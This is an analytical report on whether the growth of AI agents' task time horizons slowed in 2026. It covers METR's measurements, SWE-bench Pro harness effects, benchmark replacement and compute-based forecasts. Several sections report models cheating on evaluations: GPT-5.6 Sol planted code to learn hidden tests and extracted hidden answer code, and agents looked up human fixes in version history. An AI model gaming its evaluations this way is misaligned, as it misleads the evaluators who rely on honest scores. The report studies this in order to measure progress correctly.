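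Claude Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November with a time horizon of almost five hours, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. If the horizon had grown from GPT-5's level at Greenblatt's pace, doubling every 170 days, it would have been about 7.5 hours on the enlarged suite by then.

These results reversed the mood, but the evidence for the reversal was also uneven. The lower bound of the interval for Opus 4.5 was 1 hour 49 minutes, below GPT-5's estimate. The intervals exaggerate the doubt about which model was better, though, because errors in shared tasks affect both. METR measured a horizon of 6.5 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released at almost the same time as Opus 4.6. Counting from o3, the horizon doubled every 115 days if the endpoint is Opus 4.6 and every 175 days if it is GPT-5.3-Codex. tdo thought the difference was probably noise.

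Growth in the 80% horizon took longer to recover. On the original suite, the horizon was 27 minutes for both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, so β-redex was right about 2025 on that measure. On the enlarged suite, growth since o3 looked slow until Mythos Preview.

| Newest model | Doubling time since o3, 50% horizon | Doubling time since o3, 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 158 days | 275 days |
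| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 115 days | 191 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | at most 119 days | 121 days |

An analyst who reported only the 80% horizon could therefore have argued for a slowdown for another five months, from the same test runs.

### How Gemini 3.1 Pro changed other models' estimates

A new release can even change the estimates for models that came out before it. In February 2026, one forecaster tried to predict METR's results for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex from scores on other benchmarks. The forecaster extended Epoch AI's capabilities index with four more tests, including ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual puzzles) and Terminal-Bench 2.0 (tasks on a computer's command line). The forecaster then converted each model's ability score on the extended index into hours, using a line fitted to eight models that METR had already measured.

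The two new models, GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6, had only one benchmark in common, Terminal-Bench 2.0, on which they scored 65% and 63%. But Anthropic had also published a very high score for Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-2, which the index treated as the hardest test. That score put Opus 4.6 far above the 7.9 hours that the forecaster's followers had expected on average, while GPT-5.3-Codex came out close to their guess of 8.7 hours.

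Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with many benchmark scores, including an even higher one on ARC-AGI-2. This kind of index estimates a test's difficulty from how well models do on it. The new result made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and SWE-bench Pro harder, so the older models' unchanged scores now implied different abilities. After the refit, GPT-5.3-Codex was slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 11 hours.

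METR's measurements were in the opposite order, at about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, 6.5 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex and 5 hours 50 minutes for Gemini 3.1 Pro. That order is also uncertain, because the interval for Opus 4.6 is wide. Still, the refit moved the forecast for Opus 4.6 away from the eventual result, because the refit depended mostly on a few scores. The forecaster had already suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI were publishing the benchmarks on which their models did best, and that older scores from independent testers were more trustworthy.

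### Which models get onto the chart

The rule for choosing which models to include can change the trend as much as any single release. The next table shows line fits under four such rules, using METR's estimates on the enlarged suite for models released between February 2025 and March 2026.

| Models included | Number | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 5 | 99 days |
| Frontier models | 7 | 117 days |
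| Every model METR measured on this suite | 13 | 136 days |
| OpenAI's models | 6 | 198 days |

Someone who followed only OpenAI would have concluded that the old seven-month trend was back. Its models' horizons fell from 6.6 hours for GPT-5.2 in December to 6.5 for GPT-5.3-Codex and 5.7 for GPT-5.4 in March, though METR's correction may explain part of the fall. Over the same winter, Anthropic's longest horizon more than doubled. Tracking one developer removes differences in how companies build and tune their models, but it shows only that company's progress, and people tend to choose a company that has just pulled ahead or fallen behind.

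A frontier-only rule sensibly measures how good the best available agent is, but it also tends to select lucky measurements. Suppose that four models are equally good and that each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of half a doubling. The highest of the four estimates will then be about half a doubling too high on average. At one doubling every four months, that overstates progress by about two months. If evaluators test more models each year, this error grows and makes the trend look steeper. The rule also excludes disappointing releases, since a model that fails to set a record never enters the fit. In METR's merge-rate study, the same rule excluded GPT-5, which changed the estimated slope.

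Restricting the chart to flagship models keeps the disappointing ones and leaves out small, cheap releases, but it requires a judgment about which models are flagships. Leaving the two Codex models out of the 13 gives 134 days. Leaving out Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which set a record but was only a mid-sized model, gives 142 days. A strict rule would also drop the 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were better than the larger Claude 3 Opus.

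METR warns readers not to treat its list of tested models as a complete record of the most capable ones. It gives priority to evaluations that inform judgments about risks from autonomous AI, and sometimes tests a model out of curiosity. An evaluation needs about 1,000 runs, which are then checked for cheating and for running out of budget, and typically takes at least one to two weeks. In its May 2026 update, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without an estimate.

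Delays in publishing estimates can make progress appear to slow temporarily. METR published its estimate for GPT-5.1 Codex Max on the day of release, but took 25 days for Opus 4.5 and 77 for Gemini 3 Pro. For a month, the newest point on the chart fit the view that progress was slowing, even though the model that would contradict it was already available. A pause in releases, such as the one Anthropic announced in late 2026, would leave a similar gap. METR also publishes only estimates it considers reliable, so the strongest models are the most likely to be missing once they become too capable for its tasks to measure.

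### When the score depends on how cheating is counted

METR (2026) ran into a different problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model raises its score by exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. It normally counts such runs as failures, but counting them differently changed the result enormously.

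| Treatment of the flagged runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Implied doubling time since o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 175 days |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 85 days |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | | under 62 days |

Every way of scoring runs where the model cheated has a bias. The model might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Leaving the runs out removed all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model. The rate of cheating may also depend on the wording of the instructions, which has little to do with programming ability.

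The choice also determines whether the model belongs in a frontier series. GPT-5.6 Sol is excluded at 11.3 hours, just below Opus 4.6, but at 71 hours it sets a new record and sharply raises the end of the trend line.

METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend. That is a reasonable way to assess one model, but because the judgment relies partly on the trend, it isn't independent evidence that the trend continued.

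### A checklist for a claimed bend

These checks apply equally to claims of slowing and claims of acceleration. The first check is a simple version of the stability test Epoch AI ran on its growth curves.

1. Refit the curve without the newest model, then without the oldest. If the bend disappears either time, it depends on one release.
2. Move the start date by six months in each direction. Be suspicious if the analyst picked it after seeing where the curve turned.
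3. Work out how far apart the "bend" and "no bend" forecasts are for the newest model, and compare that gap with the uncertainty in its score.
4. Find out which models are missing, and whether the analyst fixed the rule for including them before seeing their scores.
5. Make sure that every score comes from the same version of the tasks, with the same treatment of faults and cheating.
6. Look for the same bend at another success rate and in another developer's models.
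7. Ask which future result would count against the claim. Malo and colleagues say this in advance for their own argument, which relies on agents becoming more capable, by listing a longer doubling time as evidence against it.

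## Do harder tests and newer models show a slowdown?

The 2026 models show no clear slowdown on tests that a computer can grade. METR's November 2026 update, which uses much longer tasks than before, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and the leading score on SWE-bench Pro more than tripled in eight months. The same models do much worse on work that people have to judge, but nobody has measured that work long enough to know whether progress on it is slowing.

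### METR's longer tasks

In a February progress report, METR (2026) wrote that it needed to design longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian note that the old chart ends with Claude Mythos Preview in May because cheating spoiled the June measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had planted code in its trial submissions to learn about one task's hidden tests and, in another task, had extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer.

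Kinniment and colleagues published the update on 20 November. It covers public models and focuses on abilities that matter for AI research and development. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work.

METR counts a task as long only if it is one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour math problems would count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. Debugging a complex system is a better example, since each fix may expose a fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

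Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. In the old suite, Nguyen and Fithian counted expert estimates for 29% of the tasks. Errors in these estimates distort the doubling time mainly if they grow with task length. Suppose that each time the estimated length doubles, the true length rises only 1.74-fold, which is 0.8 doublings. A measured doubling time of 3.6 months would then correspond to a true one of 4.5 months. If METR's times were accurate for the shorter tasks but inflated for the longer ones, the error could hide a rise in the doubling time from 3.6 to 4.5 months.

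The reported doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is between METR's January figures for models released since 2023 and for those released since 2024. By this estimate, progress has not slowed back to the old pace of doubling every seven months.

GPT-6 Astra and other recent models have a horizon of about 40 hours, or a working week. This is also at the upper end of the January forecast by Cotra, who gave only about a one-in-five chance of a longer horizon by the end of 2026. But that forecast was for the old suite, and a 40-hour horizon on different tasks may not represent the same ability.

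### SWE-bench Pro in different harnesses

SWE-bench Pro, released by the data company Scale AI, has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. OpenAI puts the frontier pass rate at 23.3% and, eight months later, 80.3%. These two figures show that agents improved a great deal, but not whether they improved faster in the first half of the period or the second. The figures are also comparable only if the two models ran in similar harnesses.

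In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, tested how much the harness matters. CAIS ran every model in the same setup, Terminus-2, which provides a command line and no other tools. It also ran OpenAI's models in Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness, and compared its results with developers' published scores.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Developer's figure |
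|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 51.4% | | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 56.7% | | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

The developers' figures for the three large models rise from 51.6% to 53.4% to 57.7%. In the uniform harness, the score rises to 56.7% and then falls to 50.5%, so someone who saw only those results might think progress had stopped in February. The gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is 5.3 points in CAIS's runs but only 1.8 in Anthropic's figures. Each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so some of these differences are probably noise.

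Using one harness for every model can still favor some models over others. OpenAI's models consistently did better in Codex than in a plain command line, by 4 points for GPT-5.4 and by 25 for GPT-5. The plain command line therefore handicaps GPT-5 more than GPT-5.4. A uniform harness measures how well models work with basic tools. To find out what the best available agent can do, we would need to test each model in a harness that suits it.

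Suppose the harness behind the 23.3% score lowered its model's result by 25 points. The frontier would then have risen from 48.3% to 80.3%, a gain of 1.1 in log-odds per half-year instead of 1.95. That is close to the gain of about 1.2 on SWE-bench Verified between August 2025 and April 2026, so the harness could account for much of the apparent difference in pace between the two tests. It could hardly account for the whole rise, since 32 points in eight months is still fast.

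Cheating could also raise the later scores. In harnesses with a command line, CAIS found agents looking up the human fix in the project's version history or downloading the repaired code. CAIS hid the history and blocked access to GitHub, but warned that more powerful models may find other ways to cheat and that the official version of the tasks may remain unprotected. If newer models cheat more often, their scores will overstate how quickly models are improving at programming.

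CAIS also plots scores in its uniform setup for models since GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. Its series covered nearly two years by the release of GPT-5.4, while OpenAI's comparison covered eight months. But the leading score on SWE-bench Pro has passed 80% and many of the benchmark's original tasks were faulty, so a flattening now would be as hard to interpret as the one on SWE-bench Verified.

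### Three versions of FrontierCode

Cognition's FrontierCode has stricter grading, which should leave more room for scores to rise. Lu and colleagues reported that its first version had an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-bench Pro, meaning it wrongly accepted far fewer changes.

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led the first version of Cognition's test with 51.8% on the full set of tasks. Cognition then revised the test to version 1.1 and launched version 2.0 on 27 October. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) compared models on version 2.0, and Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 49.1%. That is 2.7 points below the best score five months earlier, probably because the test changed, since the newer model is stronger on other tests.

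Epoch AI avoids this mistake by including only results from version 1.1 in its FrontierCode series, which makes the series short. Version 2.0 was less than six weeks old at the start of December, and comparing models at one moment can't show whether progress is slowing. The best public model still fails about half of the test, which leaves room to measure improvement in the next few releases.

### How replacing tests distorts the pace

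Neither old tests nor new ones measure pace well on their own. Suppose, for example, that agents improve by exactly one unit of log-odds every six months. Within each test, all tasks are equally hard, but the tasks on the new test are four units harder than those on the old one.

| Month | Old test | Gain in points | New test | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | | 1% | |
| 6 | 50% | 23 | 2% | 1 |
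| 12 | 73% | 23 | 5% | 3 |
| 18 | 88% | 15 | 12% | 7 |
| 24 | 95% | 7 | 27% | 15 |
| 30 | 98% | 3 | 50% | 23 |
| 36 | 99% | 1 | 73% | 23 |

Suppose developers switch to the new test in month 24. The score they report rises by 7 points in the six months before the switch and by 23 points in the six months after it. Agents improve at the same rate throughout, but scores on the old test suggest that progress is stalling, and scores on the new one suggest a breakthrough.

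The switch can even hide a real slowdown. If agents improved only half as fast from month 24 on, scores on the new test would go from 27% to 38% and then to 50%. Those gains of 11 and 12 points are still larger than the 7-point gain on the old test just before the switch, so the slowdown would look like a recovery. Someone who always follows the newest test may never see a slowdown, because people keep replacing tests when scores would stop rising quickly.

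Converting the scores to log-odds solves the problem in this example but not in practice. Old tests contain faulty tasks, which limit gains near the top of the scale. On a new test, the first scores may come from a basic harness, while later ones benefit from harnesses and training aimed at that kind of task. Log-odds gains on two tests also aren't quite comparable. The same improvement in ability will produce a larger gain on a test whose tasks are similar in difficulty than on one that mixes easy and hard tasks.

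How builders choose tasks can add to the early rise in scores. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each candidate task, and the builder keeps only the tasks the model failed on a single attempt. The model's starting score on the new test would be 0%, but it would score about 50% if it tried again, as would any equally capable model. The real effect is probably smaller, because repeated attempts at the same task usually give the same result, but builders still have a reason to measure the starting score with fresh attempts.

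Joining results from METR's two suites can be misleading. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on the old suite in February 2026, and GPT-6 Astra had one of about 40 hours on the new suite by 20 November. That is 1.7 doublings in nine and a half months, or one every five and a half months, which looks like a marked slowdown from one every 3.6 months. But 8 hours is a better central estimate for Opus 4.6, and starting from there gives one doubling every four months, so the slowdown mostly disappears. The interval for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, so we can't be sure that horizons rose between that model and GPT-6 Astra.

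The safest way to link two tests is to run the same models on both. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of the 33 models on its old chart when it enlarged its suite in January. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the harness, and some had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. The new tasks raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55%. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that equals more than two months of progress, so a few models tested on both suites can't link them very precisely.

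### Indexes that span several tests

An index can use many tests at once to make the link, as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* does. The November update also introduced METR's own index, the METR Capability Index. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers wrote on 5 December that neither index shows a break in its trend around the start of 2026.

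The note was about a series that does show a speed-up. OpenAI had published results for 13 of its base models, from GPT-3.5 onwards. Base models are models before the later training that makes them useful as agents. OpenAI measured how well each one predicts text from a fixed sample of the company's own code. The average prediction error, called the loss, fell roughly four to ten times faster from early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, depending on how METR fitted the trend. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, and the two companies used different text.

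Because all 13 models face the same text, a change of test can't explain the acceleration. But prediction error, or loss, is a poor guide to how well agents work. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, pointed out that large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly increased capability on Epoch AI's index while barely changing the loss. METR's researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use a long output, such as many steps of reasoning, to reach an answer. Progress in that skill could raise benchmark scores without lowering the loss. The falling loss is therefore weak evidence that coding agents' progress sped up in 2026, and no evidence that it slowed.

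An overall index could also hide a stall in programming if mathematics scores kept improving. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra took the lead on Epoch AI's index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On the software engineering part of the index, Fable 5.1 led with 167 to Astra's 164. Astra's overall lead therefore came from mathematics, where it scored 170.

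Neither of the two indexes shows a break, which is compatible with METR's estimate that progress at one company, Anthropic, sped up in October 2025. According to Mowshowitz, METR also found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration.

The evidence on checkable work makes a stall during 2026 very unlikely. It also counts against a large slowdown, since METR's horizons, SWE-bench Pro and the two indexes have different weaknesses but all kept rising quickly. A modest slowdown is harder to rule out. If the doubling time had lengthened from 3.6 to 4.5 months over the summer, errors in the estimated task lengths and the change of suites could easily have hidden the difference.

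### Work that people have to judge

The acceleration that Epoch AI found may not extend to work that a program can't check, such as choosing a new research direction, where success is vaguely defined and takes a long time to confirm.

METR's update includes some tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's own research, and staff scored the results. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had used a similar test in September to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5, with a dataset of conceptual arguments that people had rated.

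Models have nevertheless improved at designing evaluations. A year earlier, METR had rated their work "clearly below the bar", while newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". The newer rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless METR set the bar below the level at which it would use an evaluation. Two ratings are too few to show whether progress has slowed, and a third might not be enough because we don't know how large the step between the two labels is.

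Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tasks and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them. Matt Putz of METR told *MIT Technology Review* that such work is "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects trends in it to remain hard to establish. METR included only a few judgment tasks, so any forecast based on them is even more uncertain.

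Epoch AI ran a more practical test with tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index. This is good evidence that a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee acceptable work, but it isn't evidence of a slowdown. Hong compared models available at about the same time, and models can improve a lot before any of them meets a fixed standard.

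*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the strongest claim that AI's performance on real work lags behind its performance on benchmarks. It uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' use of AI. OpenAI had acknowledged that its models did worse on tasks its staff assigned than on METR's original suite. At an 80% success rate, the horizon on such tasks was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. For the same models, horizons extrapolated from Epoch AI's index to METR's scale were 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

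Naam also compares the companies' figures with an estimated frontier of 26.7 hours on 1 September, which gives much larger ratios of 133 and 177. This change of model makes the gap about four times as wide. METR's November results suggest that 26.7 hours is too high. If the working week in those results is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are, and the success curve has a steepness of 1, the 80% horizon would be only about 10 hours. A better extrapolation would therefore narrow the gap, but the frontier would still be roughly 40 to 70 times the companies' figures.

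Some of the remaining gap may come from tasks that no agent could complete, perhaps because essential information is missing. Naam lists this among the objections from critics. Its effect on an 80% horizon can be very large. If a share $u$ of tasks is impossible at every length, and $h$ is the 50% horizon on the others, then

$$h_{80} = h\left(\frac{0.2-u}{0.8}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With a steepness $\beta$ of 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of $h$ when every task is possible. It falls to an eighth of $h$ if 10% of tasks are impossible and to a fortieth if 18% are. At 20% it no longer exists, because the agent's success rate is below 80% at every task length. Impossible tasks could shrink the horizon tenfold without any difference in the agent's ability. They could explain a gap of 40 times or more only if their share were very close to 20%.

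Progress can be fast even when the gap between $h_{80}$ and $h$ is large. If the share of impossible tasks stays the same, $h_{80}$ is a fixed fraction of $h$, so both double at the same rate. Naam's evidence on pace comes from OpenAI, where the horizon on internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts implied. According to Faisal, the gap between Naam's real-world figures and the AI 2027 scenario roughly tripled after June.

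The meaning of a tripled gap depends on how fast the scenario's horizon grew. If it tripled over those months, the real horizon did not change. If it rose sixfold, the real horizon doubled, about as fast as METR's trend. Naam's direct comparison with METR's trend is more informative than the comparison with AI 2027, whose forecasts speed up over time. But the METR comparison covers only about four months. At METR's reported pace, horizons should slightly more than double in that time, so a moderate error in either measurement could change the conclusion.

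The tasks may also have changed. METR gives each model the same tasks, but employees choose what to delegate and may delegate harder work as models improve. The success rate could then stay flat while agents take on harder work, much as merge rates in Hua's study stayed flat after developers switched to stronger models. To find out whether progress on judged work has slowed, evaluators would need to keep a fixed set of such tasks, have the same people rate several generations of models without knowing which model they are rating, and repeat the exercise for at least a year.

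## What would slowing or stalling mean for forecasts?

A slowdown that takes most of a year to confirm can move a long-range forecast by years. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, agents would go from week-long tasks to year-long ones in about 20 months. At METR's older pace, that would take more than three years.

### From a working week to a working year

If an agent's time horizon is $h_0$ today and doubles every $D$ months, the number of months until it reaches a target $H$ is

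$$T = D\,\log_2\frac{H}{h_0}$$

The best models in Kinniment and colleagues' update have a horizon of about a working week (40 hours). A working month (167 hours) is 2.1 doublings away, and a working year (2,000 hours) is 5.6. The table's starting date is 20 November 2026, when METR published the update.

| Doubling time | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks | Date for year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
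| 3.6 months | 7 months | 20 months | July 2028 |
| 7 months | 14 months | 40 months | March 2030 |
| 12 months | 25 months | 68 months | July 2032 |
| Stall | never | never | never |

Slowing delays distant targets more than near ones. If the doubling time rises from 3.6 to 7 months, month-long tasks are delayed by 7 months and year-long tasks by 19. An error in the starting point matters less. If the best horizon today is really 20 hours, every target is one doubling further away, which adds 3.6 months in the first row and a year in the third.

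Forecasts also depend on when a slowdown starts and whether it lasts. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months for six months and every 7 months after that, agents reach year-long tasks in 34 months. If progress stops for six months and then resumes at the old pace, they reach them in 26 months.

All these dates are for a 50% success rate. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, so requiring more reliability adds a roughly fixed number of doublings. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, year-long tasks at 80% are two doublings further away, which puts them 28 months away at the current pace and 54 months away at the older one.

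Cotra questions whether agents need a year-long horizon to handle large projects. A project that takes months usually consists of smaller pieces, whereas a one-hour debugging task is almost impossible to divide among several people. In the extreme case, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents planning the work and others carrying it out. Eighty hours is one doubling from 40, or three if "consistently" means 80% of the time. Three doublings take 11 months at the current pace and 21 at the older one, so a return to the older pace would delay such agents by less than a year.

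Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. But the argument affects how much a slowdown matters, because a forecast depends less on the doubling time when fewer doublings remain before agents can do the work someone cares about.

### How long a change of pace would take to confirm

Suppose each model's true horizon could be between half and twice the estimate, roughly the 95% interval METR gave for GPT-5. That is an uncertainty of one doubling in either direction. To detect a change of pace, we compare a new model with an older one. If their errors are independent, the uncertainty in the difference is $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} = 1.41$ doublings.

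A stall becomes detectable once the old trend predicts a larger rise than that, which takes about five months (1.41 × 3.6). If the pace only halves, the gap between trend and reality grows half as fast, so the slowdown takes about ten months to detect, which is half of the 20-month forecast for year-long tasks.

| New doubling time | Wait with independent errors | Wait if half the error variance is shared |
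|---|---|---|
| No further growth | 5 months | 4 months |
| 12 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| 7.2 months (half the pace) | 10 months | 7 months |
| 4.5 months | 25 months | 18 months |

The last row shows the modest slowdown that METR's change of task suites could have hidden in 2026. It would delay agents' reaching year-long tasks by only five months, from 20 months to 25, which is about when the slowdown would become clear.

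Even these waits are optimistic, because after five months a real stall would produce a statistically significant result only half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, evaluators would need to wait about seven months after a stall, or 15 months after the pace halved. They would also need a new frontier model to test at that point. For models near the limit of a task suite, the uncertainty is much larger than a factor of two. If it is a factor of four either way, all the waits double.

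The wait can be shorter if models share some of their errors, such as the same percentage error in every task's length, because shared errors cancel out when we compare two horizons. The last column of the table assumes that half of the variance in each model's error is shared. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' intervals by 14% but barely affected the doubling time.

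METR notes that its intervals for the doubling time reflect how much the estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks. They exaggerate the uncertainty about a change of pace while the tasks stay the same, because errors from the choice of tasks then cancel when models are compared. This stops being true when METR replaces tasks, as it did in January, when the new suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 0.6 doublings and Claude Opus 4.5's by 0.15. Compared with using the old suite for both models, testing GPT-5 on the old suite and Opus 4.5 on the new one would have overstated progress by 0.15 doublings, and the reverse would have understated it by 0.6.

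Some shared errors don't cancel even when every model is tested on the same suite. If the new models have all reached unusually hard tasks, or the longest ones in the suite, their progress can appear to slow when it hasn't. Testing more models on the same suite will reduce the random error, which makes the false slowdown look more certain. Only testing on different tasks can reveal the error.

### A slower supply of computing power

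The amount of computing power that developers use for training and experiments has grown exponentially along with time horizons. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen to horizons if that growth slowed. Their model has two equations:

$$h = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-b}\,E^{\lambda}$$

Here $h$ is the time horizon, $C$ is the computing power used to train a model, and $E$ is the computing power used for experiments. $A$ measures how efficient the training methods are, so doubling $A$ has the same effect as doubling $C$. The second equation describes how experiments improve those methods. Because $b$ is positive, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last, so developers need more and more experiments to maintain the same pace.

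If experiments grow at a steady rate, the efficiency $A$ settles into growing at $\lambda/b$ times that rate. Writing $g$ for relative growth rates, we get

$$g_h = \eta\left(g_C + \frac{\lambda}{b}\,g_E\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more training compute. Horizons and computing power both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and Whitfill and colleagues infer from this that $\eta$ is constant. If so, halving the growth of both kinds of computing power halves the growth of the horizon and doubles its doubling time.

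Whitfill and colleagues tested whether $\eta$ is constant on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models use the same methods but different amounts of computing power. On logarithmic scales, one shared slope accounted for 91% of the variation in horizons within the families, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model had used its computing power. But the points flattened somewhat at the top, which may mean extra computing power has less effect on the largest models. The researchers had to estimate many of the horizons from other benchmarks, and they don't consider the test decisive.

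One forecast assumes that growth in computing power slows from about 2028, based on OpenAI's own projection of its spending. AI would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. It would reach 80% seven years later than the simple trend suggests. The delays are longest for distant targets because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period.

That forecast starts from the seven-month doubling trend. If the doubling time were 3.6 months, agents would reach month-long tasks in mid-2027, before the projected slowdown begins. If the pace halved at the start of 2028, year-long tasks would arrive 27 months after November 2026 instead of 20. The same slowdown would cause a delay of seven months instead of several years, because agents would make most of the progress before it started.

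The recent acceleration is also hard to reconcile with the model. In OpenAI's data up to 2025, horizons and computing power grew at nearly the same rate. If they still did, a horizon doubling time of 3.6 months would require computing power to grow about tenfold a year, up from a little over threefold at the seven-month pace. If computing power grew more slowly than that, something else must have contributed to the speed-up.

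One candidate is AI systems' own work on AI research. The model assumes that computing power, not labour, limits experiments, which rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves itself faster and faster without more hardware. METR's assessment of Anthropic tests this assumption. According to Mowshowitz, METR found that AI's research work probably caused most of the recent acceleration there. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a twofold speed-up from extra labour rules out the strongest claims about a hardware bottleneck. Davidson still thinks that a bottleneck could appear later, and that some better methods may emerge only when developers train larger models.

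In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add labour to the second equation. Suppose that labour and computing power matter equally for improving methods, that both grow at the same rate, and that $\lambda/b$ is 1. If a hardware shortage then halves the growth of computing power while labour keeps growing as before, horizon growth falls by 37.5% instead of the 50% the main model predicts. A doubling time of 3.6 months would become 5.8 months instead of 7.2.

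### Limits of reinforcement learning

Growth in reinforcement learning could also slow while total computing power keeps growing. When developers spend little on a training method, they can quickly increase its share of the budget, but that share can't exceed 100%.

Suppose that total computing power triples each year and that reinforcement learning starts with 1% of it. If the computing power used for reinforcement learning grows tenfold each year, it will reach the total in just under four years. After that, it can grow only threefold a year, which is about half as many doublings per year. Progress from reinforcement learning would slow before then if developers kept most of the computing power for other kinds of training.

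There is some evidence that spending more on reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a large jump. In August 2025, Greenblatt observed in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much larger than GPT-4's, but that progress that year had involved no very large jumps. The faster progress of 2026 weakens the case that the method was already close to its limit. Davidson counts reinforcement learning among the reasons progress has recently become easier for the same amount of research effort.

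If this limit caused a slowdown, it should appear first in programming and mathematics. Work that people have to judge might show little change. A general shortage of computing power would be more likely to slow both kinds of work.

### Deliberate delay

Developers can also choose to slow down. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI companies must improve capabilities more slowly so that work on reducing risks can keep up. He added that progress "will still seem fast".

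Amodei announced on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said Anthropic wanted better protection against theft of the model and more confidence that it would behave as intended, and that no security or safety incident had prompted the delay. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post about the announcement, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety work.

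Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week pause would be hard to see on METR's chart. If all progress stopped for that long, horizons would end up 0.4 doublings behind the trend, or about 23% shorter, which is well within the error of a single measurement.

The real effect is probably much smaller, because one company delayed one stage of training while its smaller-scale research continued. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the AI Futures Project modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. At the current pace, horizons grow by less than 2% in three days.

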